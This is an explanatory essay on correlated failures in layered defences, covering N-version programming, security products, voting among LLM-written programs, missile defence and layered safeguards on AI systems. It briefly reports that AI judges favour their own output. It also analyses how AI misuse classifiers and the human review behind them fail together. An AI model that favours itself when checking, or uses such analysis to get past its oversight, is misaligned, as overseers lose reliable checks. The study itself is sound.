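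Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But on 1,255 of the million cases, at least two programs failed. If they had failed independently, at the same individual rates, there would have been about 126 such cases.

Knight and Leveson measured the gap with a z-statistic, which is the difference between the observed and expected counts divided by the standard deviation that independence implies:

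z = (1,255 − 126) ÷ 11.2 ≈ 100.5

A value above 2.33 would have been enough to reject independence at their chosen 99% confidence level.

At least three versions failed together on 704 of the million cases. If the versions had failed independently, their separate failure rates would predict less than one such case. On two cases, eight versions failed together.

The results also include conditional failure rates for particular pairs of programs, as if one program were the first layer and the other the second. Each pair in this table has one program from each university.

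| First program | Second program | Second's failure rate on all cases | Second's failure rate when the first has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version 8 | Version 20 | 0.09% | 100% (323 of 323) |
| Version 20 | Version 3 | 0.23% | 35% (325 of 936) |
| Version 3 | Version 22 | 0.97% | 2.3% (52 of 2,297) |
| Version 6 | Version 22 | 0.97% | 1.3% (15 of 1,149) |

Version 20 was right on more than 99.9% of cases, but it would have been useless as a check on version 8 because it failed on every case that version 8 did. Version 22 was the least reliable program, yet it would have caught almost everything that version 6 got wrong. Nobody could have predicted this from the programs' separate failure rates or from where their programmers studied.

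About half of the 45 faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Some of these were mistakes in geometry. To check whether three points lie on a straight line, a program can measure the angle they form, which is zero or 180 degrees if they do. More than one student forgot the 180-degree case. This fault caused 231 failures in one version and 37 in another because the rest of the code differed, but the first version failed whenever the second did. Four students compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not with the limited precision the programs used.

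The students gave surprisingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, which fits the idea that some parts were hard for everyone. Knight and Leveson also suggested that compilers and testing may catch unusual mistakes more readily than common ones. Debugging would then act as a first layer, and the faults that survived it would tend to be the ones programmers share.

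### Objections to the experiment

Knight and Leveson expected people to object that students are not professional programmers. They pointed out that many of the students had worked in industry, and that the one with the most experience of real-time systems wrote a program that shared several faults with others. They also rejected similar teaching as an explanation, because the students came from varied backgrounds and the common faults in their preliminary analysis all involved programs from both universities. They did not think an ambiguous specification was to blame either, because an earlier experiment had exposed its problems and they had rewritten it.

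Other limits are harder to dismiss. The programs were only 327 to 1,004 lines long and all solved the same problem, and Knight and Leveson said they did not know whether the result would extend to others. They concluded only that N-version programming may be less reliable than the theory of independent failures predicts, and that its use in systems on which lives depend should wait for more evidence.

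Supporters of the method criticised the experiment for years. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* (1990), Knight and Leveson complained that some of these critics had described their work inaccurately. There is still room for disagreement about what the experiment tested. Avizienis (1990), in *Software Fault Tolerance*, describes a development process that explicitly requires diversity, isolates the teams, and sets procedures for communicating with them. Knight and Leveson kept the students apart but did not impose any development method, which left diversity largely to chance. The experiment is therefore very strong evidence that separate work does not guarantee independent failures, but weaker evidence about how far deliberate diversity can reduce the overlap.

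Hardware engineers look for ways their components could fail together and change the design to remove them. Knight and Leveson suggested that programmers might need to do the same. Fifteen years later, Littlewood and colleagues reviewed the field and found clear evidence that using different designs improves reliability somewhat, but no agreement on how much. Engineers could not reasonably assume that the designs would fail independently, and measuring the actual dependence was hard.

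### Security products and attackers who adapt

Companies often put several security products in series and multiply their miss rates to estimate how many attacks will get past all of them. Dark Reading's *When Layers On Layers Of Security Equals LOL Security* quotes a briefing by NSS Labs, a firm that tested such products. Its research found that this calculation significantly overestimates the protection, because the threats that get past different kinds of product are strongly correlated. In its example, an intrusion prevention system, which looks for signs of attack in network traffic, and an advanced firewall each let through 1 attack in 100, so multiplying predicts that 1 in 10,000 will get past both.

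The quoted passage gives the direction of the error but not its size, so a buyer would still need the joint result for that pair. Shared methods are one likely reason for the overlap. Rahul Kashyap of the security company Bromium told Dark Reading that layers that all work by recognising the signatures of known attacks share the same basic weakness.

Kashyap had also taken a publicly known piece of malicious software and kept altering the attack until it got past seven layers of protection on a single computer. All of the layers depended on the kernel, the core of the operating system, which partly explains why they failed together. The attacker's persistence also matters, because a random sample of attacks contains whatever mix of easy and hard cases is in circulation, whereas an attacker who can try again will discard the versions that fail.

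In the example of easy and hard cases, this changes the mix before anything reaches the first layer. If attackers learn to send only hard cases, each layer misses 50% instead of 5.9%, and 25% of attacks get past both, ten times as many as before, even though neither layer has become worse at detecting either kind of case. Miss rates measured on last year's attacks, even joint miss rates for the actual pair of products, can therefore be far too low for attackers who have studied the defence.

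### Programs written by language models

N-version programming has stayed rare because human programmers are expensive. AI coding agents, which use a language model to write and run programs, make extra versions cheap. But many models learn from much the same public text and code, so one might expect them to do badly on the same problems.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated Knight and Leveson's experiment with the original specification. They used 69 combinations of five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages. Forty-eight of the resulting programs passed a screen of 200 tests and were then run on a million random cases, where 27 of them never failed. At least two programs failed together on 429 cases, while about 115 such cases would be expected if the programs failed independently.

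This excess, a factor of 3.7, is smaller than the factor of ten in 1986, but that does not show that the agents were more independent than the students. One very poor program failed 10,469 cases, and chance overlaps with that program account for roughly three-quarters of the 115 expected coincidences. Among the 17 programs written in Rust, we would expect about 5 coincidences if failures were independent, but there were 419.

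The number of coincidences was also 419 in each of the other two languages, as one would expect if programs in all three shared a mistake. Most of the failures came from two conditions that test whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle through all three points. When the points form a long, flat triangle, a smaller circle can contain them, so these programs gave the wrong answer. Twenty-one programs failed at least once. In 121 of the 210 possible pairs of these programs, both failed on exactly the same cases, so using one to check the other would catch none of their failures. Most of these pairs came from different agent systems.

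Even so, voting helped. Ron and colleagues took the majority answer from each of the 17,296 possible groups of three programs. These groups failed 131 cases on average, compared with 387 for single programs. The worst group failed 419 cases, while the worst single program failed 10,469. About 68% of groups and 56% of single programs never failed.

Much of this gain came from outvoting the one poor program, which accounted for more than half of all single-program failures. Voting works very well against a mistake that only one of the three programs makes, but it doesn't help when two of them share the mistake. A customer might also have done well without voting, since all eleven programs from OpenAI's Codex that passed the screen had no failures in the million cases.

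### A wider test with twelve models

Ron and colleagues used only one problem. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues used 224 programming-contest problems, excluding those that nearly all or nearly none of the programs solved. Twelve models each wrote solutions in five programming languages, in response to three kinds of prompt. One kind asked for step-by-step reasoning, and another asked for an unconventional solution. Before looking for shared failures, the researchers discarded the roughly 41% of solutions that failed a few basic tests.

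For each pair of remaining programs that made mistakes, they compared how many tests both failed with how many both would fail by chance. If one program fails F₁ tests out of T and the other fails F₂, they should share F₁ × F₂ ÷ T failures on average if they fail independently. For example, two programs that each fail 5 tests out of 20 should share 1.25. About 66% of pairs shared significantly more failures than expected by chance on ordinary tests, and 72% did on tests of extreme or unusual inputs.

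This comparison treats every test as equally difficult, which Nogueira and colleagues list as a limitation. Some of the overlap must come from tests that are hard for any programmer. This complicates any explanation of why models make the same mistakes, but it doesn't justify multiplying their failure rates, because variation in difficulty is one of the reasons multiplying gives the wrong answer.

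The researchers then simulated a majority vote and counted a group of programs as correct on a problem only if the vote passed every test. They divided the gain from voting by the gain that independent failures would have produced:

share of gain achieved = (reliability with voting − average reliability of one program) ÷ (reliability under independence − average reliability of one program)

Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. With independent failures, reliability would therefore have reached roughly 0.95.

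| Five programs that vote | Share of the possible gain achieved |
|---|---|
| All from the same model | 0.24 |
| All in the same language | 0.37 |
| All from the same kind of prompt | 0.42 |
| From at least two different models | 0.44 |
| From the best-matched pair of models | 0.69 |

Mixing models helped most. In groups of three, all twelve models gained a larger share of the possible improvement when combined with other models than with copies of themselves. Mixing languages helped a little, and changing the prompt made hardly any difference, even when the prompt asked for something unconventional. Of all the pairs, OpenAI's GPT-OSS and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash had the least overlap in their failures.

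But no group beat the best single model. GPT-OSS alone had a reliability of 0.98, while the most reliable pairing, of GPT-OSS with GPT-4.1-mini, reached 0.97. A weaker partner brings its own mistakes into the vote, and its different strengths may not make up for them. This doesn't carry over directly to layers in series, where a weak second layer can still catch something without overruling the first. (It may also raise false alarms, which these figures leave out.)

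Programs that fail on different tests can also share a fault. Nogueira and colleagues read about 650 faulty programs by hand. On one problem, 34 faulty solutions showed 16 different patterns of failure, but most of them came from the single error of looking at overall quantities, such as the size of a grid, instead of how the values were arranged on it. A tester who counted the patterns would greatly overestimate how varied the programs were. A new set of inputs could easily make them fail together.

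### Whether better models will share fewer mistakes

The evidence is mixed on whether more capable models share fewer mistakes with other models. In Nogueira and colleagues' data, the stronger models' errors overlapped less with those of other models, apparently because they avoided simple errors that the weaker ones all made. But according to Ghanem, Goel and colleagues measured how often models agree on wrong answers, after allowing for chance, in *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (2025), and found that mistakes become more correlated as models become more capable.

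The two results don't necessarily conflict, since they come from different measures. A stronger model could avoid the careless errors that weaker models share and still have trouble with the same few hard questions as other models of similar strength. Nogueira and colleagues did not test the largest models of the time, and much stronger ones have come out since, so neither pattern is a safe guide to the newest models.

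This matters most when one model checks another's work. Other research that Ghanem cites found that models acting as judges recognise and favour their own output. Two companies with entirely separate staff, management and finances might still license the same model, so a review by the second company may repeat the first one's mistakes. Existing standards for independent software review cover the organisations, so applying them would not reveal the shared model.

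Ghanem proposes measuring the overlap directly. Testers would give the checking model some flawed code by the model it is meant to check, along with some flawed code from elsewhere, and compare how often it misses the flaws:

ratio = (miss rate on the first model's own flaws) ÷ (miss rate on flaws from elsewhere)

A ratio of 1 indicates independence, and a higher ratio means that the checker is weakest where it is most needed. Ghanem suggests reporting a separate ratio for each type of flaw, because a checker might be independent for memory errors but not for mistakes about who has permission to do what. Testers would also need to repeat the measurement whenever either model changes. Human checkers may not be independent either, since a person who reads the model's verdict before forming an opinion may adopt its mistakes.

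## Missile defence from 1985 to today

In March 1983, President Ronald Reagan asked American scientists to find a way of making nuclear weapons "impotent and obsolete". The research programme that followed was the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), which critics nicknamed Star Wars. Its planners envisaged stopping a Soviet missile attack with several layers of weapons, some on the ground and some in orbit. Such a defence can fail in every way described so far, and nobody can test the whole system against a real attack beforehand.

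### Three chances to stop a missile

A long-range missile's flight has three phases. In the boost phase, its engines carry it into space. It then releases a small vehicle called a bus, which sends each warhead on its own path and may also release decoys. In the midcourse phase, the warheads and any decoys coast through space. In the terminal phase, they fall back through the atmosphere.

The Eastport Study Group, the SDI's panel on computing, set out the basic plan in *Summer Study 1985* (1985). Each phase of a missile's flight would have at least one layer of defence, with its own sensors and weapons.

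| Phase | Time available | What the layer has to hit | Share of orbiting weapons within reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boost | A few minutes | One large, fragile missile with a very bright exhaust | 2.5% if all missiles come from one place, about 10% from a wide area |
| Midcourse | 20 to 30 minutes | About ten warheads per missile, plus decoys | 30% to 40% |
| Terminal | As little as 40 seconds | Warheads, once the air has slowed the light decoys | None (this layer would use rockets on the ground) |

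The boost phase offers the best target, because one hit removes all of a missile's warheads and decoys. Any missile that gets through leaves all of them for the midcourse layer. Suppose each missile carries 10 warheads and 90 decoys, roughly the proportion in *"Star Wars" Revisited* (Bowyer, 2002), which describes planning for tens of thousands of warheads and hundreds of thousands of decoys. If 100 missiles take off, the midcourse layer has to deal with 1,000 objects when the boost layer stops 90 missiles, and 2,000 when it stops 80.

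The objects also arrive in bunches, a hundred to a missile. Even if missiles get through boost independently of one another, the number that do has a standard deviation of 3, or 300 objects. If the 10,000 objects flew separately, each with the same 10% chance of getting through, the standard deviation would be only 30 objects. A midcourse layer that can handle 1,200 objects would then almost never run short of capacity, but with the objects in bunches it runs short in about one attack in five.

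The Eastport group expected that the same orbiting weapons could serve in both the boost and midcourse phases, so the two layers might not be separate. A fault in those satellites would then weaken both layers, and any rocket they fired during boost would be unavailable in midcourse.

Decoys create another difficulty in midcourse, because the defence has to decide which objects to shoot at. *A Simple Model for Calculating Ballistic Missile Defense Effectiveness* (Wilkening, 1999) describes two kinds of error. The defence can mistake a decoy for a warhead and waste interceptors on it, or mistake a warhead for a decoy and not shoot at it.

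When a defence is set to miss fewer warheads, it also mistakes more decoys for warheads. Suppose a single missile carries 10 warheads and 90 decoys. A cautious setting might recognise 99% of the warheads but mistake half of the decoys for warheads, so the defence would have to shoot at about 55 objects. A stricter setting might mistake only 10% of the decoys and recognise 90% of the warheads. The defence would then shoot at only 18 objects, but it would let one warhead through. A defence that knows little about the enemy's warheads will probably have to choose the cautious setting, and so will need many more interceptors.

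The three layers have an advantage over a stack of similar layers because their weak points differ. A light balloon that looks like a warhead in space falls behind once it reaches the atmosphere. An attacker can cool a warhead so that heat-seeking interceptors can't find it in space, but it heats up again on the way down. A warhead that swerves in the atmosphere might evade the terminal layer and still be an ordinary target in midcourse. In the terms that Littlewood and Miller used for software, the covariance between these layers could be low for some threats.

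However, an attacker could instead use a short-range missile that carries chemical or biological weapons and releases tens or hundreds of small bomblets early in its flight. The bomblets are hard to track and too small for interceptors that have to collide with their target, so they could defeat every layer after the boost phase. Wilkening concludes that a defence against them needs a boost-phase layer.

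### How Wilkening's model works

Many models of missile defence estimate how many warheads will get through on average. Wilkening, who was writing about the smaller defences that the United States was considering in the 1990s, used a stricter test. The defence has to stop every warhead, with some stated probability. The chance that it destroys a particular warhead is:

K = P(track) × [1 − (1 − k)ⁿ]

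Here k is the chance that a single interceptor destroys the warhead, and n is the number of interceptors fired at it. If the shots are independent, (1 − k)ⁿ is the chance that they all miss. P(track) is the chance that the defence detects the warhead, follows it accurately, recognises it as a warhead and gets this information to the interceptors. If any of those steps fails, all n shots are useless, so Wilkening calls these common-mode failures and keeps P(track) outside the bracket.

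If the attack contains W warheads and K is the same for each, the chance of stopping all of them is K^W. The next table applies this formula to ten warheads, with k = 0.7 and P(track) = 0.99.

| Interceptors fired at each warhead | Chance of destroying a given warhead | Chance of stopping all ten | The same, if tracking never failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 69.3% | 3% | 3% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 35% | 39% |
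| 3 | 96.3% | 69% | 76% |
| 4 | 98.2% | 83% | 92% |
| 10 | 99.0% | 90% | Over 99.9% |

With this tracking, the chance of stopping all ten warheads cannot exceed about 90%, however many interceptors the defence fires. Shared causes limit the benefit of extra pumps in the same way. To have an 80% chance of stopping all ten, the defence must stop each warhead with a probability K of at least 0.978, so P(track) must be at least 0.978 even if the interceptors never miss.

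Wilkening considers four interceptors per target a reasonable practical maximum, because the defence has to track each one in flight and a later interceptor may mistake an earlier one for the target. The shots also may not be independent, because a near miss can knock a warhead off course or change how it looks to a sensor, which makes the next shot easier or harder.

### Two layers and a shared failure

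For a defence with several layers, Wilkening multiplies their leakage rates:

K = 1 − (L₁ × L₂ × … × Lₘ)

L₁ is the chance that a warhead gets through the first layer, and so on up to Lₘ for the last. The formula assumes that common-mode failures between the layers are negligible. Wilkening states this assumption and adds that there are few ways to test it under realistic wartime conditions.

If each of two layers destroys 97% of warheads, the chance that a given warhead gets past both is 0.03 × 0.03, or 9 in 10,000. The defence then has about a 91% chance of stopping all 100 warheads in an attack, compared with 5% for one such layer alone. This is a very large gain from adding a layer, and even a small shared failure can remove most of it:

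| Failure that disables both layers | Chance of stopping all 100 warheads | Average number that get through |
|---|---|---|
| None | 91.4% | 0.09 |
| 0.1% chance, separately for each warhead | 82.7% | 0.19 |
| 1% chance, separately for each warhead | 33.5% | 1.09 |
| 1% chance, for the whole attack at once | 90.5% | 1.09 |

A failure shared by both layers can affect warheads separately or the whole attack at once. Slight differences in manufacture might make an occasional warhead look like a decoy to both layers' sensors, while a software fault might shut down both layers.

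In the last two rows, the same number of warheads get through on average, but the attacks turn out very differently. If the failures are separate, two attacks in three result in at least one explosion, usually only one or two. If a single failure covers the whole attack, the defence nearly always does well, but 1 time in 100 it stops nothing. A test that counts only attacks with no leakage makes the second defence look much better, although it is the one that could lose a hundred cities. (Such a failure would also be very hard to find in trials, since 99 trials in 100 would go well.)

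Wilkening's own two-layer example is a regional defence of the kind that might protect Japan or South Korea. The upper layer uses THAAD, an American high-altitude interceptor system, or a similar system on ships. The lower layer uses PAC-3, a version of the Patriot missile. To have an even chance of stopping all of an enemy's 100 warheads with four interceptors per warhead in each layer, the defence needs a k of about 0.6 and a P(track) of about 0.94.

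With those values, each layer destroys about 91.6% of the warheads it engages. A warhead has a 0.7% chance of getting past both layers, and the defence has a 49% chance of stopping all 100. Wilkening warns that this result is valid only if common-mode failures between the layers are below about 0.1%. A common-mode failure rate of 0.1% per warhead lowers the chance of stopping all 100 only to about 45%, but a rate of 1% lowers it to 18%.

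The calculation also assumes that each layer does its own tracking. A P(track) of 0.94 means that each layer fails to track 6% of warheads, so if those failures are independent, both layers fail to track the same warhead 0.36% of the time. If the lower layer instead relies on the upper layer's radar, any warhead that the radar misses gets past both, and the chance of stopping all 100 falls from 49% to about 0.2%, even though the interceptors are just as good.

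### Patriot missiles in 1991

The values of k in these examples are what designers hoped for. In the 1990s, they expected each interceptor to succeed about 80% to 85% of the time, but the best evidence from an actual war indicated a much lower success rate.

In the 1991 Gulf War, American forces used an earlier version of Patriot, PAC-2, against Iraq's Al Hussayn missiles, which were modified Soviet Scuds. Shortly after the war, the official success rate was 96%. Critics challenged it, and the Army reduced its claim to 40% of the missiles aimed at Israel and 70% of those aimed at Saudi Arabia. The Army counted an interception as successful if it destroyed the warhead, damaged it or pushed it far enough off course to spare the target. The Army had "high confidence" that the warhead was destroyed in only 25% of intercepts. The General Accounting Office, which investigated for Congress, found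 evidence of a destroyed warhead in only 9%, and the true figure may have been lower.

Wilkening estimates that a single shot has a chance of success between 0.09 and 0.25, and possibly less. If tracking never failed, four independent shots, each with a 0.8 chance of success, would destroy a warhead 99.8% of the time. With a 0.25 chance each, they would destroy it 68% of the time, and with a 0.09 chance each, only 31%.

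Iraq's missiles were so badly built that they broke up on the way down, surrounding the warhead with fragments, and swerved unpredictably. These defects were unintentional, and Patriot's designers had not expected them. Both affected every interceptor aimed at a given missile, so a defence planner who used k = 0.8 and added more interceptors to be safe would have been multiplying a number that was wrong for all of them in the same way.

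Breaking up a missile can also make the next layer's task harder. An interceptor might cut a Scud's empty fuel tank in two and leave the warhead intact. The lower layer then has several objects to choose from instead of one. Wilkening's model leaves out this complication.

### The dispute over SDI software

A computer would have to decide which weapon shoots at which target, because there would be only minutes to do it. The SDI's managers therefore set up an advisory panel on "battle management" in 1985, later known as the Eastport Study Group. One of its members, the software engineer David Parnas, had worked on military aircraft software for more than eight years. He resigned in June and explained in eight short essays why he thought the battle-management software could never be trustworthy. The rest of the panel published its report in December.

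The Eastport group concluded that the software was feasible only if the designers made it easy to write. The contractors who briefed the panel had designed the sensors and weapons first and treated software as something to add at the end. The panel preferred to organise the defence as groups of satellites that could act largely on their own. Close coordination, for example to stop two weapons from shooting at the same missile, would improve performance by only about 20%, and the panel thought it would make the system much harder to test.

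If the parts of a defence were loosely coordinated, engineers could also infer how the whole would perform from tests of small pieces of it. The panel pointed to America's nuclear missiles, which nobody has fired all at once. If a type of missile has hit its target in 16 of 20 tests, planners assume that about 80% would do so in a war. The panel gave "independence" as one reason for this confidence, because one missile's malfunction does not usually cause another's. The other reason was diversity, because the United States has several kinds of nuclear weapon and an enemy is unlikely to find a countermeasure to all of them.

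This argument is sound for averages. If 1,000 missiles each have an 80% chance of hitting, 800 will hit on average, even if their failures are correlated. The argument is less reassuring about the worst case, because a design fault could affect every missile of one type, so it helps to use several types.

The panel was writing about parts of the defence that work side by side, and its argument does not extend to successive layers. The results of weapons within a layer are added, and averages can be added whether or not the failures are independent. The leakage rates of successive layers have to be multiplied, which is valid only if the layers fail independently, and separate computers alone do not ensure that. A test in which the midcourse layer intercepts two objects gives little information about how it will handle two thousand.

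The panel's report notes that complex computer systems may work perfectly when lightly loaded but fail when heavier loads produce unexpected combinations of delays. The panel also wanted to keep some communication between layers, which helps protect the terminal defences from overload. The midcourse layer should choose its targets so that no single area receives more warheads than its terminal defences can handle, and this requires information about where all the warheads are heading.

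Parnas (1985) argued in *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* that programmers would have to make assumptions about enemy warheads and decoys, and that the enemy could change some of these on the day of battle. The programmers also could not test the system under realistic conditions. In other military projects, programmers fix faults in the field, and Parnas mentions that the Navy flew them out to ships by helicopter, but a nuclear war would be over too soon for such repairs.

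Engineers can build "fail-soft" software, which keeps working at a reduced level when some of its parts fail. Parnas had seen this succeed only when past experience showed which failures were likely, failures were rare and statistically independent, the system had spare capacity, and missing a deadline did no lasting harm. In his essays, Parnas argued that an SDI system would meet none of these four conditions. An attack would damage many components at once, at the moment of greatest load.

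In a public debate at MIT in 1985, Parnas spoke against the system and Charles Seitz, a computer scientist who had stayed on the panel, spoke for it. Bowyer, who built a university teaching module around recordings of the debate, sums it up as Parnas saying "We can't test it" and Seitz replying "We can build it". Seitz argued that engineers understand hierarchical systems well and can build them from separate modules, which makes them more reliable. Bowyer judges that Parnas was essentially right and that Seitz did not refute his argument. Seitz's claim may well be true, but it doesn't supply a realistic test of the system.

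Part of the disagreement was about the standard the system had to meet. Parnas took Reagan's words literally and asked whether people could trust the defence enough to stop worrying about nuclear missiles. The Eastport group thought a defence would be useful if it stopped enough warheads to leave Soviet planners unsure that an attack would succeed, and it did not expect the first version to be nearly perfect. An estimate of average performance may be good enough to create that uncertainty, which makes the group's case for testing small parts stronger. In *Star Wars Software*, part of an exchange in *Science*, Cohen and Seitz (1986) complained that Parnas and another critic, Lin, were responding to their own concerns and not to the group's report.

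### What the Office of Technology Assessment concluded

The Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), which advised Congress on technical questions, published a long study of the SDI in 1988. In its chapter on software, the OTA took a position closer to Parnas's, but it did not call the project impossible.

OTA noted that engineers usually estimate a complicated system's reliability from the failure rates of its components, assuming that they fail randomly and independently. It found this assumption invalid for software, because a spare copy of a program fails on the same inputs as the original, and because programs depend so closely on one another that one failure often causes more. Even if the SDI's satellites had worked in separate groups, as the Eastport panel wanted, a fault in a program they all carried could have stopped every group.

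Supporters of the SDI often compared it to the American telephone network, which was also very large and relied on software. OTA listed seven characteristics that lead people to trust such systems, and the telephone network had all of them. People had used and abused it for years, its environment was predictable, its failures did little harm, and its requirements were stable. Its designers had also built on well-understood earlier systems, kept the design simple and followed a disciplined process. The SDI lacked the first five characteristics, and it was too early to judge whether its design would be simple and its process disciplined.

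Engineers who designed and maintained the telephone network's switching systems told Congress that new equipment rarely worked reliably when first connected, despite rigorous tests. They could reroute calls while they fixed it. A missile defence would probably be used for real only once, with no chance to fix faults and try again. Safeguard, an American missile defence from the 1970s, had been tested against only one or two missiles at a time.

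OTA was also cautious about the Eastport group's solution. It noted that the panel had not released the analysis behind its 20% figure. Reducing coordination would simplify communication, but each battle computer would have to track more objects and distinguish warheads from decoys on its own. Designing a system to exchange a little tracking data would also be nearly as hard as designing one to exchange a lot, because the procedures for reliable communication are much the same. OTA accepted that a better system architecture might make the software more dependable, but could find no way to measure by how much.

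OTA's main conclusion was that nobody could ensure that the software would not fail catastrophically when first used. Simulated battles could reveal that it was undependable, and success in them would give some confidence, but nobody could quantify that confidence. Some developers told OTA that the project was still worth attempting in stages, as long as the government was prepared to abandon it if nobody could show that the system was trustworthy. OTA warned that this could be expensive, since the country would have to keep its other options open in the meantime.

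This conclusion means that Wilkening's formula has no reliable figure for the last row of the table of shared failures. A software fault that disables every layer makes the defence fail against the whole attack at once. The defence is still quite good if the probability of such a fault is 1%, but if it is 30%, better interceptors will make little difference. OTA thought nobody would know which figure was true.

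### Smaller attacks

After the Cold War, American planners turned to the threat of a few missiles from a country such as North Korea, or an accidental launch by Russia or China. Bowyer thinks Parnas's argument is less decisive for these smaller attacks. A defence against a handful of warheads can have far more capacity than it needs, so it may still succeed when some of its parts fail. Few people could imagine having that much spare capacity against tens of thousands of warheads. Spare capacity is one of the four conditions that Parnas thought fail-soft software needed.

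Spare capacity doesn't help against a wrong assumption. During a dispute over software that the American company TRW had written to tell warheads from decoys, a team of outside experts found the programs "well designed" and thought they would work properly if the Pentagon was right about which warheads and decoys an enemy would use. Parnas had raised the same problem more than fifteen years earlier.

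Bowyer quotes a review which found that 6 of 20 attempts over 15 years to destroy a target by hitting it directly had succeeded. None of the targets manoeuvred to avoid the interceptor or used realistic decoys, and none of the tests used a complete battle-management system. The interceptors were early prototypes, so the 30% success rate is weak evidence of how well later ones would perform. The lack of realistic decoys is a more important limitation, because it means the tests did not measure P(track) in the conditions that would probably reduce it most.

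The American Physical Society returned to the subject in 2025 with *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense*, which considered only North Korean missiles. The report concluded that many hard problems would probably remain unsolved for at least 15 years. It estimated that a boost-phase defence would need about 16,000 interceptors in orbit to counter ten solid-fuel missiles launched in quick succession. Most of the interceptors would be over other parts of the world at the time, as the Eastport group's earlier figure of 2.5% had implied.

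### Running out of interceptors

A defence that can track and hit its targets may still run out of interceptors. One way to save them is to fire once, check the result and then fire again only at the survivors, which Wilkening calls "shoot-look-shoot". If k is 0.7, firing four interceptors at each of ten warheads uses 40. Firing one at each leaves three survivors on average, and firing three more at each of those brings the total to 19. But this method takes more time, and the defence has to see correctly which warheads it has destroyed. Wilkening found that it would save nothing in defending the whole United States, because it shortens the defence's range, which would require four to nine sites instead of one.

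Decoys use up interceptors quickly. If an attacker adds two convincing decoys for each of ten warheads, 100 interceptors have to cover 30 objects, or only about three each. With the values used earlier, this reduces the chance of stopping all ten warheads from 83% to about 69%.

The attacker can also concentrate its missiles on one site. In Wilkening's regional example, 400 upper-layer interceptors would be enough if the missiles were spread evenly over four sites. If the attacker can aim a whole day's launches at a single site, the defender needs 520. This assumes that the attacker can fire only a tenth of its missiles in a day, and that trucks or aircraft can bring more interceptors to the threatened site within 24 hours.

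Two layers save interceptors much as two rounds of firing do, because the lower layer shoots only at what the upper layer misses. In the regional example, if all 100 warheads are heading for areas that both layers protect, the upper layer needs 400 interceptors and misses about eight warheads. The lower layer can engage those with roughly 34 interceptors, so a stock of 60 would seem to leave a generous margin.

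If the upper layer then runs out of interceptors before an attack, all 100 warheads reach the lower layer. Its 60 interceptors are enough for 15 warheads. It destroys about 14 of those, so about 86 of the 100 get through.

Interceptor stocks have become a practical concern. CNN reported in July 2025 that American forces had fired 100 to 150 THAAD interceptors, about a quarter of the US stock, while defending Israel against Iranian missiles during the twelve-day war in June. The United States had received 11 new interceptors in 2024 and expected 12 in 2025. At that rate, replacing those fired would take at least eight years.

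## Layered safeguards on AI systems

Developers of public AI models can observe their safeguards in daily use, which nobody can do with a missile defence. The safeguards still depend on one another, and some layers never receive the cases that an earlier layer misses.

### The usual layers

A developer usually starts by training the model to refuse dangerous requests. Classifiers, smaller AI systems that look for particular kinds of content, check users' requests and the model's answers and can block either. Monitoring software looks for patterns of misuse across an account's conversations. Human reviewers then examine the suspicious conversations and may close the account.

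Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) calls a combination of safeguards "defense in depth". The company says that no single safeguard on its Fable 5 model is perfect, but that together they make the model very difficult to misuse. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for its GPT-6 Astra model treats training as the main protection against misbehaviour by the model itself, and monitoring as "an additional layer".

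*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to an official definition of defence in depth, since governments and international organisations nominated experts to advise on it. It describes defence in depth as layers of "independent safeguards", so that if one fails, others can still prevent harm. It compares these layers to vaccines, masks and hand-washing, which together reduce infections substantially although none always works. Because this definition includes independence, a developer who adds a safeguard also needs some reason to think it will work when the others have failed.

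AI companies seem to multiply failure rates less openly than the chemical industry does. Bengio and colleagues note that the companies' safety frameworks typically set no numerical risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power. The product rule probably influences the companies through a general impression that four imperfect layers must make one very good defence.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of safety methods for AI systems that predict their surroundings, recommends that safeguards rely on partly independent observations, models and authority, so that one corrupted component does not defeat every layer. Several of the usual layers do poorly by this standard. Anthropic, for example, builds its misuse classifiers from versions of Claude, the same family of models that the classifiers monitor. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) counts a single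 model as one layer, however much safety training it has received.

Some layers are outside the AI company, and Bengio and colleagues give the example of controls on the reagents needed for a biological attack. A supplier's check on customers before selling them these reagents does not rely on the model's refusals or the developer's classifiers, so it probably shares fewer causes of failure with them.

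### Reviewers who see only what a classifier flags

A second layer may examine everything that the first lets through, as an employee does with emails that get past a spam filter. Human reviewers of AI conversations usually do not, because there are far too many to read. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* describes trained staff who assess accounts and conversations after an automated system has flagged them.

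Suppose a classifier flags 90% of misuse, and reviewers confirm 95% of the misuse that it flags. Someone who applies the product rule will multiply the two miss rates, 10% and 5%, and conclude that only 0.5% gets through. That could be right if the reviewers examined the cases that the classifier missed, but they never see them. The defence stops a case only if the classifier flags it and a reviewer then confirms it:

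share stopped = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%

share missed = 100% − 85.5% = 14.5%

Out of every 100 cases of misuse, the classifier misses 10 and the reviewers wrongly dismiss 4.5 more. The total of 14.5 is 29 times the product rule's estimate of 0.5. The reviewers also miss every case the classifier misses, so their failure probability given a classifier miss is 100%.

| Change to the defence | Share of misuse missed |
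|---|---|
| None | 14.5% |
| Reviewers never dismiss a real case | 10% |
| The classifier flags 99% of misuse | 6% |
| A second team must also confirm each case, and confirms 95% | 18.8% |

Better reviewers can never bring the figure below the classifier's own 10%, and an extra round of review makes it worse.

Developers still have a good reason to use this arrangement, since it reduces the risk of punishing innocent users. If the classifier wrongly flags 1% of a million harmless conversations, and reviewers wrongly confirm 1% of those flags, the number of users wrongly accused falls from 10,000 to 100, though each round of confirmation also lets more harmful conversations through.

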